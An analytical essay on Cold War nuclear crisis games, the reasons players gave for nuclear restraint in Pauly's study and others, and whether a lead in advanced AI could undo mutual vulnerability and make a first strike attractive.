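# Mutual Vulnerability and Restraint: Cold War Crisis Games and the Race for AGI

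## Crisis games, assured retaliation and the idea of a decisive AI advantage

In a crisis game, teams play governments in an invented crisis and decide what to do, and a control group rules on the results. American universities, research institutes and government departments ran many of these games during the Cold War, and the players usually stopped short of using nuclear weapons. Emery reports in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) that players crossed the nuclear threshold in two of the 26 such games that the political scientist Reid Pauly studied.

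Fear of retaliation is a familiar explanation for restraint. Once each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy much of the other's country, whoever struck first would be devastated too. Some writers on artificial intelligence now think this mutual vulnerability could end, because a state far enough ahead in AI might locate its rival's missiles and submarines, disable them, or shoot down whatever they launched. Leaders who expect such a system may weigh war and peace differently even before anyone builds it.

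Restraint is a player's or government's choice not to take a violent step that is open to it. Not using nuclear weapons is one kind of restraint and staying out of war is another, and a government can show one without the other. The United States, for example, sent half a million troops to Vietnam but never used a nuclear weapon there.

### Inside a crisis game

The format originated at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute funded by the US Air Force. According to Emery, RAND's social scientists played four rounds of a "Cold War Game" between February 1955 and April 1956, with specialists acting as the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. Players submitted written moves to referees, who could reject a move as unreasonable for that government and could leak it to the other side, whole or garbled. A separate group called Nature supplied events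 that no government controls, such as a famine or the death of a leader. Within those limits, players could do what they liked, unlike in older war games, where detailed rules determined the outcomes. Bloomfield's *Political Gaming* (1959) adds that a war game normally ends with a victor, whereas in a political game victory "is not a very meaningful concept".

Lincoln Bloomfield, a former State Department official, ran the games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes the second one in detail. It lasted three and a half days in September 1960, and its scenario was a revolt against a pro-Western regime in a poor country. Seven people played the United States and seven the Soviet Union. In each of four periods, a team worked out what the other side was up to, settled its own strategy and reported its moves to Control, a group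 of two umpires and five consultants. Control decided the results of the moves, invented the reactions of the rest of the world and gave both teams a new situation. The teams communicated during play only through the umpires. Both teams kept avoiding the military confrontation that the organisers wanted to study, so the umpires sped up the clock overnight and presented each side with losses it could hardly accept without at least considering sending forces. The game ended in hostilities. Anyone looking for signs of caution in a game record has to allow for this kind of intervention.

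The players were an elite from varied backgrounds. Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, counted 148 senior participants in MIT's nine games up to 1964. About a third held policy or staff jobs and the rest did research or teaching; 36 came from the armed services, 18 from the State Department and four from the CIA. Almost two thirds of those who answered the question described their involvement as extreme or intense, but about half of those asked what had felt unreal named Control's handling of the game. The Pentagon's own series on Southeast Asia, the Sigma games of 1962 to 1967, drew more senior players. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a public event about the series, listed among them the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, the CIA director John McCone and the Air Force chief Curtis LeMay. The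 archive entry for the *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* gives about four players a side, while the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Game Outline* lists three teams of about fifteen. The agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* records military players ranging from lieutenant colonels to major generals, and notes that senior or cabinet-level games usually took place three or four times a year. In most of these games, Americans had to guess how the Soviets would move. Bloomfield himself warned in 1959 that nobody could be sure "culture-bound Americans" would react like the people they were imitating.

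### Mutual vulnerability

Assured retaliation, also called a secure second-strike capability, is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy much of the attacker's country. A state gets it by making its weapons hard to destroy all at once, putting them on submarines, in hardened silos and on mobile launchers. When two rivals both have it, neither can attack the other and escape ruin, a condition called mutual vulnerability. *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* (D'Ambruoso, 2023) describes the result as a world in which the "loser" of a nuclear war can still do damage to the "winner" that no country would accept. Scholars named this change the nuclear revolution.

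Two sides can be mutually vulnerable even if their arsenals are unequal. One side may have ten times as many warheads and still be vulnerable if enough of the other side's weapons would survive a first strike. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the race to build advanced AI, point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China and still be unwilling to lose one major city in it. D'Ambruoso makes a similar point about North Korea, whose small arsenal has helped to deter the United States. A government may therefore hold back even when the threatened damage falls well short of national ruin. Equal arsenals can also be unstable. If two rivals had the same number of bombers but each kept them all on three known airfields, each would have a strong reason to strike first.

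The moral taboo on nuclear use is a separate restraint. D'Ambruoso lists a tradition of non-use alongside mutual vulnerability and the fear that fighting will escalate out of control. The tradition could stop a government from using the bomb even against an enemy with no bomb and no nuclear ally, who could not retaliate in kind. Fear of escalation is harder to distinguish from vulnerability, since people usually fear that escalation will end in a nuclear exchange. A game record may show only that the team considered nuclear weapons and decided against them, whichever of these restraints led to the decision. Telling them apart requires cases where retaliation was absent or doubtful.

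Defence deters in another way, by making an attack fail. Under mutual vulnerability, an attack would destroy the other side's cities, but retaliation would then destroy the attacker's own. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles, because a shield good enough to stop retaliation would have made it safer for its owner to strike first. The two governments still reasoned this way in June 1990. Katzke and Futerman cite their joint statement of that month, which sought to remove the incentives for a first strike by giving priority to "highly survivable systems".

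### When a first strike pays

A few lines of algebra show why caution is rational here. A disarming first strike is an attack that destroys or disables the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. Let *p* be the probability that it works. If it does, the attacker gains *G*. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and the attacker suffers a loss of *D*. Doing nothing counts as zero. The expected gain is *pG* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*D*, so the strike pays only if

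*pG* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or, rearranged, *p* > *D* / (*G* + *D*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 10 and *D* is 100, so that losing one's cities is much worse than beating a rival is good. The strike then has a positive expected value only if *p* exceeds 100/110, or about 91 per cent. A leader who felt 80 per cent sure of success would face an expected gain of 8 and an expected loss of 20. If *D* is 1,000, *p* must exceed about 99 per cent.

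Those odds are harder to reach than they sound. Suppose the enemy has 100 weapons, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, and a single survivor counts as failure. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all of them only about 37 per cent of the time. To reach 91 per cent overall, the chance against each weapon has to be about 99.9 per cent. These numbers are also illustrative, and the standard is strict, since some leaders might accept one surviving weapon. The calculation also assumes independence, which would not hold if a single method worked against the whole force at once. Cutting the links that carry the order to fire, for example, could disable the weapons without the attacker having to destroy each one.

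The model omits conscience, allies, and the fallout and climate damage that even a perfect strike might cause at home. Most of these would raise the threshold for attacking. The model also treats *p* as a number the leader knows. In practice *p* is an estimate that can't be tested beforehand, which gives a cautious leader another reason to wait. The most important assumption is that not attacking has a value of zero, which presumes that things will stay tolerable if nobody attacks.

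### Preventive war and preemptive attack

Governments have two different reasons for wanting to strike first. A state launches a preemptive attack because it thinks the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of much of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran, though historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking. A state starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to be stronger later, even though no attack is imminent. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this description, because the Bush administration feared the weapons Iraq might come to have, and Iraq was not about to attack the United States.

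That administration called its policy preemption, and the two terms are still confused. Katzke and Futerman also call it "preemptive" for a rival to attack American data centres and chip factories before an AI project is complete. Under the distinction above, such attacks would be preventive, because they would respond to a shift in power that might be years away, not to an enemy order to fire.

The label matters because assured retaliation affects the two motives differently. It removes most of the reason for preemption. A government whose submarines would survive any attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is false, whereas a government with a small force under constant satellite watch may feel that it must use its weapons or lose them. Assured retaliation also makes a preventive war disastrous for the state that starts it, but it doesn't remove the underlying worry, because a rising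 state cannot bind itself not to exploit the strength it will have in ten years. Scholars who study war as a form of bargaining call this a commitment problem, and it can make a bargain fail even when both sides would gain from it.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Writers on strategy often treat the two as the same, although their military consequences could be quite different.

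A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. In discussions of AI, the idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom argued that whether the leading project would gain one depended largely on how fast AI improved. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, a lead of a few months is enough, because the leading project finishes this transition before any rival starts it. If the transition takes decades, rivals have time to copy, steal and catch up. Bostrom thought that a project with such an advantage might use it to set up a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

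The claim that an advantage is lasting, meaning that rivals could never recover from it, needs a separate argument. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1945, but its monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. People still disagree about whether that monopoly was ever decisive.

Katzke and Futerman narrow Bostrom's idea to a "decisive military advantage", which they say would require an extremely fast or discontinuous jump in capability. If improvement were gradual, other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity, or see the danger coming and interfere. The paper therefore deals with superintelligence rather than AGI, since a state might profit from AGI by spreading it through the economy, and developing it first need not bring dominance. The advantage would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still credibly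 threaten to destroy its attacker's cities has not decisively lost, however far behind it is in AI.

Katzke and Futerman take both conditions from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Their paper examines what would follow if the conditions held, but does not try to prove them. It is therefore useful for definitions but provides no evidence that such an advantage is possible.

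The nuclear condition connects Bostrom's idea to the first-strike inequality. AI would raise *p* if it found and disabled the enemy's forces, and lower *D* if it intercepted the surviving missiles. With a large enough change in either, a first strike that was irrational under mutual vulnerability would become rational.

But the inequality describes a single moment, and the AI case also involves a forecast. Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, each have assured retaliation today, so *p* is far below the threshold for both. A's leaders believe that AI will raise their own *p* above the threshold within a few years. B's leaders may well believe the same about A, and B's weapons still work. This forecast gives A a reason to wait, while for B doing nothing is no longer worth zero, even though the military balance has not changed. How does each side's caution change when one side expects the other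 to lose its ability to retaliate?

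## Why players held back in Cold War crisis games

To judge how cautious players would be without the threat of retaliation, we need to know how much of their caution came from that threat. The fullest evidence is in the records of the 26 American games mentioned earlier, which run from 1958 to 1972. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied these records to find out why the players had not used nuclear weapons. The records are useful here because only some of the opponents had nuclear weapons, and teams facing the others had less retaliation to fear.

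Game records have an advantage over the records of real crises, which governments tend to keep secret. Ludvik (2019) explains in *Article Review 120* that censors withhold the capabilities of real weapons from game files but release the deliberations, because the decisions were imaginary. After the games, the players also debated why they had acted as they did, and the files preserve those debates.

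The players knew that nothing was at stake. Ludvik accepts this as a limit but thinks the games were realistic enough to support some conclusions. He quotes John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, McNaughton said the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". His remark is good evidence of how the games felt, but people might still choose differently in a real crisis.

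### The reasons players gave

Pauly sorted the players' explanations into five categories. He took the idea from Nina Tannenwald, a historian of the nuclear taboo, who had looked for "taboo talk" in officials' discussions of the bomb. Pauly looked for that and four other kinds of talk, and Ludvik reports the results.

| Reason | What the players said | Games in which they said it | Games in which it was the only reason |
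|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy might retaliate | 12 | 5 |
| Practicality | Nuclear weapons would not help militarily | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation | Allies, the public or colleagues would react badly | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | Using them would be wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent | Using them would weaken the tradition of non-use | 1 | 0 |

Moral argument was rare, though the figure for ethics is slightly uncertain. Ludvik takes a figure of three from Pauly's tables but writes of only two near the end of his review.

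Players in one game could give several reasons, so the rows overlap. Players cited deterrence in 12 of the 26 games, which leaves 14 with no recorded fear of retaliation. At least seven games have no recorded reason at all. This minimum follows from the 21 mentions of the other four reasons. One is from SIGMA I-64, the only game where players cited practicality alone, and at least seven are from games where players also cited deterrence. That leaves at most 13 mentions for the remaining games. Reputation, ethics and precedent never appear alone, so each remaining game with a recorded reason must have at least two. The 13 mentions can therefore cover at most six more games, bringing the total with a recorded reason to no more than 19.

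These counts measure what players said, which is an imperfect guide to their motives. A team playing against the Soviet Union may not have mentioned that the Soviet Union could retaliate because it seemed obvious, in which case 12 is too low. But fear of retaliation is an easy reason to give in a room full of officers, and some players may have given it in place of a reason they found harder to defend. It isn't clear which error is larger.

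### Games that separate the explanations

Pauly allows that any of the five reasons can work alone or alongside others, which makes it hard to tell what would happen if one of them disappeared. In seven of the 12 deterrence games, the players had at least one other reason to hold back, and it is impossible to tell from the counts whether that other reason would have been enough.

Ludvik makes a version of this objection. He argues that only deterrence and practicality have any claim to be sufficient causes, because only they ever appear alone, and practicality does so in just one game. Reputation, ethics and precedent may have mattered only in combination with other reasons. Even deterrence and practicality may not have been sufficient, because players may have had other reasons that the transcripts don't record.

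A few of the games are more informative than the totals, and DETEX comes closest to an experiment on why players held back. According to a participant whom Ludvik quotes, its designers tried to "maximize the attractiveness and minimize the risk" of using small tactical nuclear weapons. The players still didn't use them. The participant explained that the American "policy makers" never saw how nuclear bombing could deter further attack. Pauly coded this passage as ambiguous. Ludvik thinks it could count as practicality, which seems the better reading, since the players doubted the bombs would work.

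DETEX is limited evidence against the simplest theory, that players held back only because they feared retaliation. The game lowered that risk, yet players were no more willing to use the bomb. But they may not have believed the risk was low. Someone who expects any nuclear explosion to end with missiles hitting American cities won't be reassured by a scenario that describes the weapons as small. Using these weapons also had a modest potential benefit. It might have discouraged another attack, which is far less than a disarming first strike would offer. Players who rejected the small weapons could still be tempted by such a strike.

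Games against non-nuclear opponents should reveal more about why players held back, since the enemy had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Pauly found that players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons in these games too, and also when using them would have brought a tactical advantage. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, John Emery's study of the early games, quotes Pauly's conclusion that when deterrence was not operating, "practicality and reputation still kept players from using nuclear weapons". SIGMA I-64, from the Pentagon's series on Southeast Asia, is the only game where players gave military uselessness as their sole reason for holding back. The enemy in Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, and a guerrilla war offers few targets for them.

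But an opponent without nuclear weapons may have allies that do. North Vietnam had Soviet support and bordered China, which had sent its army into Korea in 1950 when American forces approached the Chinese frontier. An American team could have had retaliation in mind without mentioning it. A clean test would need an enemy with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and a target worth bombing. A game in which nuclear weapons had no military use can't show whether players would use them if they could gain something by it without risking retaliation.

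EPSILON 72 shows how hard it is to separate players' reasons for holding back. The participants reported that none of them, military or civilian, had seen "any real role for nuclear weapons in the limited action" they faced. When they discussed larger wars, nobody was willing to claim that a conflict would not escalate after nuclear use, or that an escalated war would leave the United States with worthwhile political gains. "We waltzed around this question", they admitted in the report. Pauly coded the passage as deterrence. Ludvik accepts that the talk of escalation supports this, but he would have added practicality because of the first remark about limited action.

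The codes for practicality and fear of retaliation overlap because a weapon's usefulness depends on what the enemy does next. A nuclear strike that stops an armoured column is useful if the war ends there and useless if the enemy destroys a port in reply. So some of what Pauly counted as practicality may be fear of retaliation, and that part would weaken if retaliation became impossible. The same might be true of reputation, since an ally may object to nuclear use on principle or because it is within range of the enemy's missiles.

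In the two games where players crossed the nuclear threshold, Emery reports, American troops were facing serious defeat, and the participants regretted it afterwards. One of them found it "sobering and disturbing" that a handful of men could decide the fate of hundreds of millions. A team whose army is about to lose is still as exposed to retaliation as before, but holding back now has worse consequences, so doing nothing is worth less than zero in the first-strike calculation. These two games suggest that players can abandon restraint even when the enemy's arsenal is fully intact, if holding back looks bad enough.

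Two cases are weak evidence. Two uses in 26 games is a rate of about 8 per cent, but even if the games were independent trials, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 25 per cent. The games weren't independent. They drew on a small circle of organisers and players, and the control groups could push events towards or away from war.

### Doubts about the coding

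Ludvik admires the study, but his main complaint is that it tells readers too little about what the players were facing. Deterrence and practicality both depend on the military situation, so the same decision can be remarkable in one scenario and trivial in another. His example is POLEX I, which Pauly's appendix describes only as a "Poland crisis". If the crisis could have led to open war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the players' decision not to use nuclear weapons needs explaining. If it resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, there is nothing to explain, because NATO did not intervene in those invasions either.

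This affects the headline figure of 24 games without nuclear use, because in an unknown number of them the players may never have had a serious reason to consider nuclear weapons. Some of the games with no recorded reason for restraint could be of this kind, since people don't usually explain why they refrained from something that never came up.

Ludvik also finds roughly a quarter of the coding decisions debatable, in the sense that Pauly's rules don't fully explain them, though he doesn't say they are wrong. If both DETEX and EPSILON 72 belong under practicality, and neither is there already, practicality rises from nine games to 11, almost level with deterrence. A few changes in the other direction would restore the gap. The ranking of the top three reasons is therefore uncertain. The rarity of explicit moral argument is more certain, because correcting even several errors would leave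 it well behind those three.

### Officials and students

Pauly compared his senior players with undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s, and found the students much less cautious. Ludvik takes this as a warning against using surveys of the public to explain what leaders do. In the best-known of these surveys, an experiment reported in *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino found that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judged it largely by its military usefulness.

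The officials and students differed in too many ways to conclude that experience makes people careful. The officials were older and knew more about the weapons, and some had careers that a reckless performance in front of colleagues might have harmed. They also played in different games from the students. Still, if the two groups faced similar imaginary arsenals, the threat of retaliation can't itself explain why the officials were more careful. Something about them must have made them take the threat more seriously, perhaps a better grasp of the danger or a stronger sense of responsibility for what happened.

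The comparison gives some reason to trust officials more than the public with a doubtful military advantage. But people who hold back because they understand the odds will reconsider when the odds change, so there is no reason here to think officials would refuse a real advantage.

### Moral reasons that nobody voiced

RAND's games of the 1950s bear on whether players had unspoken moral reasons for holding back. Two departments at RAND built rival versions of the Cold War Game. Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' version but never in the social scientists' version, which had referees and invented famines. In one early session of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who ran a fictional Middle East, then occupied them both. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended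 in atomic war.

Emery, in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, attributes the difference to realism. The mathematicians' players jointly managed 19 countries with simple five-commodity economies, moved chips and pegs, and could see one another's boards. Designer Olaf Helmer described the human player as "something like an analogue computer". The social scientists wanted their players to think like officials, and the players said they felt the strain. W. Phillips Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote of "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom became as timid as the leaders they had criticised. Emery argues that self-interest and deterrence alone would have made players cautious in both games, so emotion and moral intuition must have contributed to the caution in the social scientists' game.

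The argument has a gap, because the two games also gave players different incentives. The mathematicians fixed the damage from a hydrogen-bomb attack in advance. At the basic level, an attacker that had not itself been hit that year destroyed 50 per cent of a fresh target's capital and 30 per cent of its population. Otherwise the figures were 30 and 15 per cent. The surviving table is terse, but it appears to mean that whoever struck first would lose half as many people in the reply. A heavier class of attack, at 60 and 40 per cent, had no such reduction. These rules at least partly reward a first strike, so the mathematicians' players may have been responding to weaker retaliation. In the social scientists' game, the Soviet team at one stage chose a "peaceful" foreign policy and avoided dramatic aggression, which gave the Americans little reason to bomb anyone. Emery is probably right that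 realism made players more careful, and Davison's observation that the same people were bolder outside the game supports him. But comparing the two games can't show how much of that care was moral.

Explicit moral argument is missing from the records of both versions and nearly missing from those of Pauly's games. Ludvik takes this as evidence against a taboo, because if officials had truly absorbed one, it would have come up. Emery disagrees, citing Carol Cohn, who spent time among American nuclear strategists in the 1980s and found that anyone who raised humanitarian concerns risked looking emotional and inexpert. People in such company may keep their moral objections to themselves. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson found something similar at the Livermore weapons laboratory, where scientists worried privately about the ethics of their work, each convinced that the others did not. At RAND,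 Jim Lipp calculated that even in the best case a hydrogen bomb used in Europe would kill nearly two million people. The result almost made him vomit, and he asked to leave the project.

Ludvik is right that the transcripts don't demonstrate a taboo, but the silence is weaker evidence against one than he suggests. Pauly's figures also contain a trace of the norm. Players in eight games worried about how allies, the public or their peers would react, which makes most sense if somebody thinks nuclear use is wrong. Pauly concluded that elite players were sensitive to whether nuclear use was appropriate and felt a shared responsibility to avoid nuclear war, although they seldom put it in moral terms. Other people's moral beliefs can restrain a leader who doesn't share them, as long as the leader needs those people's support.

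### Proud Prophet

The Pentagon's 1983 game Proud Prophet ended in general nuclear war. By then, each superpower could undoubtedly retaliate after a nuclear first strike. If mutual vulnerability reliably produced caution, the players should have stopped escalating much earlier.

The main account here is War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, by Frank Jones of the US Army War College. Schelling proposed the game to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger in November 1981 to test existing war plans under the stress of a crisis. Several hundred people took part in 12 days of round-the-clock play spread over seven weeks. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final American decisions through stand-ins. Schelling ran the control team. Defense officials and intelligence analysts played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as Americans understood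 them.

The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. Warsaw Pact forces then invaded, and the Soviet team used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When the invaders began to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery, and the Soviet team responded in kind. The front stabilised, but both sides moved up to longer-range nuclear weapons and wrecked ports and bridges across Western and Central Europe. They explained their moves over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Both sides then used strategic weapons against military targets, but also hit cities. Western Europe and Poland were in ruins, while the continental United States and the European part of the Soviet Union were still untouched. At that point Weinberger ordered the last stage of NATO's doctrine, an all-out nuclear response, and the game's death toll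 reached half a billion.

American leaders had expected the Soviet Union to accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike. The Soviet team escalated instead. Paul Bracken, a political scientist who wrote about the game, says that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards rejected several strategic concepts, including early nuclear use and launching on warning of an attack.

In Proud Prophet, as in the two nuclear games in Pauly's set, nuclear use began when one side was losing on the ground. Assured retaliation made the final outcome terrible for everyone, but it gave players no clear reason to stop at any particular step, since each step looked limited and the alternative was defeat. Mutual vulnerability restrains people most before the fighting starts, and less when a commander's front line is collapsing and the plan calls for nuclear artillery.

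The American side in Proud Prophet followed existing doctrine because the organisers wanted to find out where it led, whereas Pauly's players were freer to invent a way out. The public evidence about the game is also thin. The Pentagon has released the official report only with heavy redactions, and most of what is known comes from Bracken, from Phillip Karber, who helped to create the game and stood in for Weinberger, and from the journalist William Langewiesche. *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end* quotes a more dramatic account, in which every scenario in the game ended in total destruction however the war began. War Room describes a single war that took one course, and this more modest account is safer to use.

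Counting how often games end in nuclear war is a poor way to estimate how likely nuclear war is, because designers who want to study nuclear operations have to get their players to use the weapons. CSIS (2024), a Washington research institute, cast players as operational commanders in its games about a war between the United States and China, kept political factors to a minimum and did not try to estimate the likelihood of nuclear use. *Politically unthinkable*, an article on American scenarios of a Soviet first strike, argues that scenario designers should put the politics back in, because leaders in real crises face political barriers to crossing the nuclear threshold. This helps explain how a game can reach general war when no real crisis since 1945 has led to a nuclear strike.

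### Was Soviet retaliation assured?

The nuclear balance changed greatly over the period the 26 games cover. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In 1972, when the superpowers signed their first agreement limiting such weapons, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 built or under construction and the United States had 1,054. A player in 1972 could assume that war would destroy American cities. That was less certain in 1958 or 1961, when much of the Soviet force consisted of bombers and of shorter-range missiles that could reach Western Europe but not Chicago.

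Players in the earlier games who said they feared retaliation may have feared that a few weapons would get through, or that Europe would suffer for an American decision, even if they did not think retaliation was assured. The possible losses were large enough to make those risks frightening. The Center for Public Integrity reports early secret estimates that a nuclear war with the Soviet Union would kill 12 million Americans immediately and leave 60 million dead within a year. The Soviet Union would have had 41 million immediate deaths, so the United States would have fared much better at first but still suffered a catastrophe.

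This fits the first-strike calculation, in which leaders can stay cautious even when they have considerable doubt about whether the enemy could retaliate. An AI system that only improved the odds of a successful first strike might leave leaders about as cautious as American players were in 1961. By this calculation, the system would have to remove most of the remaining doubt about success before a strike looked attractive.

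Comparing early games with late ones could test whether caution depended on certainty. If it did, players should have talked about deterrence more and used nuclear weapons less as the Soviet arsenal grew. With only two cases of nuclear use, a decline would be almost impossible to detect. A rise in talk of deterrence might be detectable, but the overall totals don't separate early games from late ones. The organisers also didn't vary the security of the arsenals between games, as researchers later did in an experiment on vulnerable nuclear command systems.

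Players gave the risk of retaliation as their only reason for caution in about a fifth of the games and as one of their reasons in a little under half. Those figures give a rough range for how much of the caution it explains, though coding disputes and unspoken reasons could put the true share above or below that range. Retaliation was probably the largest single cause. Yet if the same 26 scenarios had been replayed with an enemy unable to retaliate, most would probably still have ended without nuclear weapons, because using them would have achieved so little in many of the situations the players faced. That estimate applies to the use of nuclear weapons in a local or limited crisis. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) stresses in its survey that nobody can credibly predict which restraining factors will matter in a future conflict. A conflict over AI would also differ from these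 games in what each side stood to win.

### Nuclear use and the decision to start a war

Pauly's players decided whether to use nuclear weapons in a crisis that someone else had written. Leaders who contemplate preventive war must decide whether to start a fight that nobody has forced on them yet. The National Institute for Public Policy defines restraint as refraining from nuclear use during a conventional conflict, or limiting the strikes once a nuclear conflict has begun. That definition suits much of the literature on nuclear weapons, but in both cases the war has already started, so it doesn't cover the decision to start one.

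Vietnam is one of several wars that a nuclear-armed state fought without using its nuclear weapons. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although Israel and Britain both had nuclear weapons. Neither used them. An accurate record of nuclear restraint in those conflicts would not show whether Egypt or Argentina was willing to go to war.

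Some players were reluctant to fight at all. In Bloomfield's 1960 game, both teams avoided a military confrontation until the umpires engineered one. But they were deciding whether to send forces into a revolt in a poor country, and either side could stay out without risking its own future. A government considering preventive war believes that holding back would put its future at risk. Most crisis games were too short for that belief to arise. Bloomfield's lasted only a few days, so the players had time to manage the revolt but no reason to ask who would be stronger in ten years. The most serious American debate about attacking the Soviet Union before it grew stronger took place between 1945 and 1954, before the first of Pauly's games.

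The players' reasons for restraint would not all carry over to a preventive war. Fear of retaliation would apply as much as in any other war, perhaps more, since a war to stop a rival's rise gives the rival strong reason to fight back with whatever it has. Practical objections are a much less dependable restraint. In DETEX and SIGMA I-64, the bomb would not have achieved enough to be worth using, but a government that expects a rival to gain lasting dominance would judge an attack by whether it stops or delays the rival. The attack also might not be nuclear. Concern for reputation could weaken too if leaders thought the alternative was permanent subordination, because allies' good opinion matters less to a state that expects to lose its independence.

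The closest thing to evidence on this point is a small group of games in which players who were already losing on the battlefield used nuclear weapons to avoid defeat, even though the enemy could retaliate. A government worried about a rival's AI would be reacting to a defeat that it only predicts, perhaps years ahead and on disputed technical evidence. To test whether a predicted defeat can have the same effect, game designers would have to tell one team that its deterrent will stop working in a few years, then ask what it wants to do today.

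## Whether an AI lead could end nuclear vulnerability

A government has good reason to fear for its deterrent only if AI could plausibly find its weapons, disable them or shoot them down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence could do all three. In his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that a lead of a couple of years would let a state destroy a rival's military power with few casualties of its own.

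Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, which he estimates at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. The comparison is a fair guide to conventional war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat doesn't show that better technology can disarm a state that has them.

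*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", the power to subdue adversaries whose nuclear weapons still work, from a "strategic monopoly", an advantage that also overturns the nuclear balance. An AI cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's critical infrastructure might bring subnuclear dominance, but a strategic monopoly would require a way to stop that country's missiles.

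### Routes to disarming a nuclear state

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Aschenbrenner expects better sensor networks and analysis to locate even today's quietest submarines, because AI could pick out their faint traces from the noise of the sea. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a "transparent ocean". Similar methods might locate missile launchers that move by road. Some experts worry about this even without superintelligence. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, thinks ubiquitous sensors and big data analysis are already making retaliatory forces vulnerable. She is quoted in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, the Arms Control Association's review of a book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist.

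The attacker must also destroy everything it finds at about the same time, since the first explosion would alert the remaining crews. Aschenbrenner imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip across the border and sabotage the weapons. In the newsletter essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale relies on speed instead. Missiles from submarines near the coast, or weapons in orbit, could hit inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a reply.

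A state with an AI lead could also attack its rival's nuclear command system instead of the weapons themselves. A cyberattack could cut the links that carry launch orders, and AI-generated deception could hide the attack until it was too late to respond. An assassin could kill whoever has the authority to launch. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the American president has sole launch authority, as far as the public knows. The president's death might therefore delay retaliation until a successor took charge.

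Missile defence would intercept any missiles the first strike missed. Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He cites as a precedent an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles. The same interception rate against 300 nuclear missiles would let three through.

An imperfect shield could still help a great deal after a first strike. In the earlier illustration, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons destroyed all of them only about 37 per cent of the time. If a shield stops 90 per cent of the survivors, each weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving the strike and getting through, and the attacker escapes unharmed about 90 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power of 100). That is almost the 91 per cent at which attacking became worthwhile. Pimpale thinks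 missile defence is what makes the scheme viable. Combining a strike with a shield is the most serious version of the technical case because neither has to be perfect.

### Fearon's reply

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

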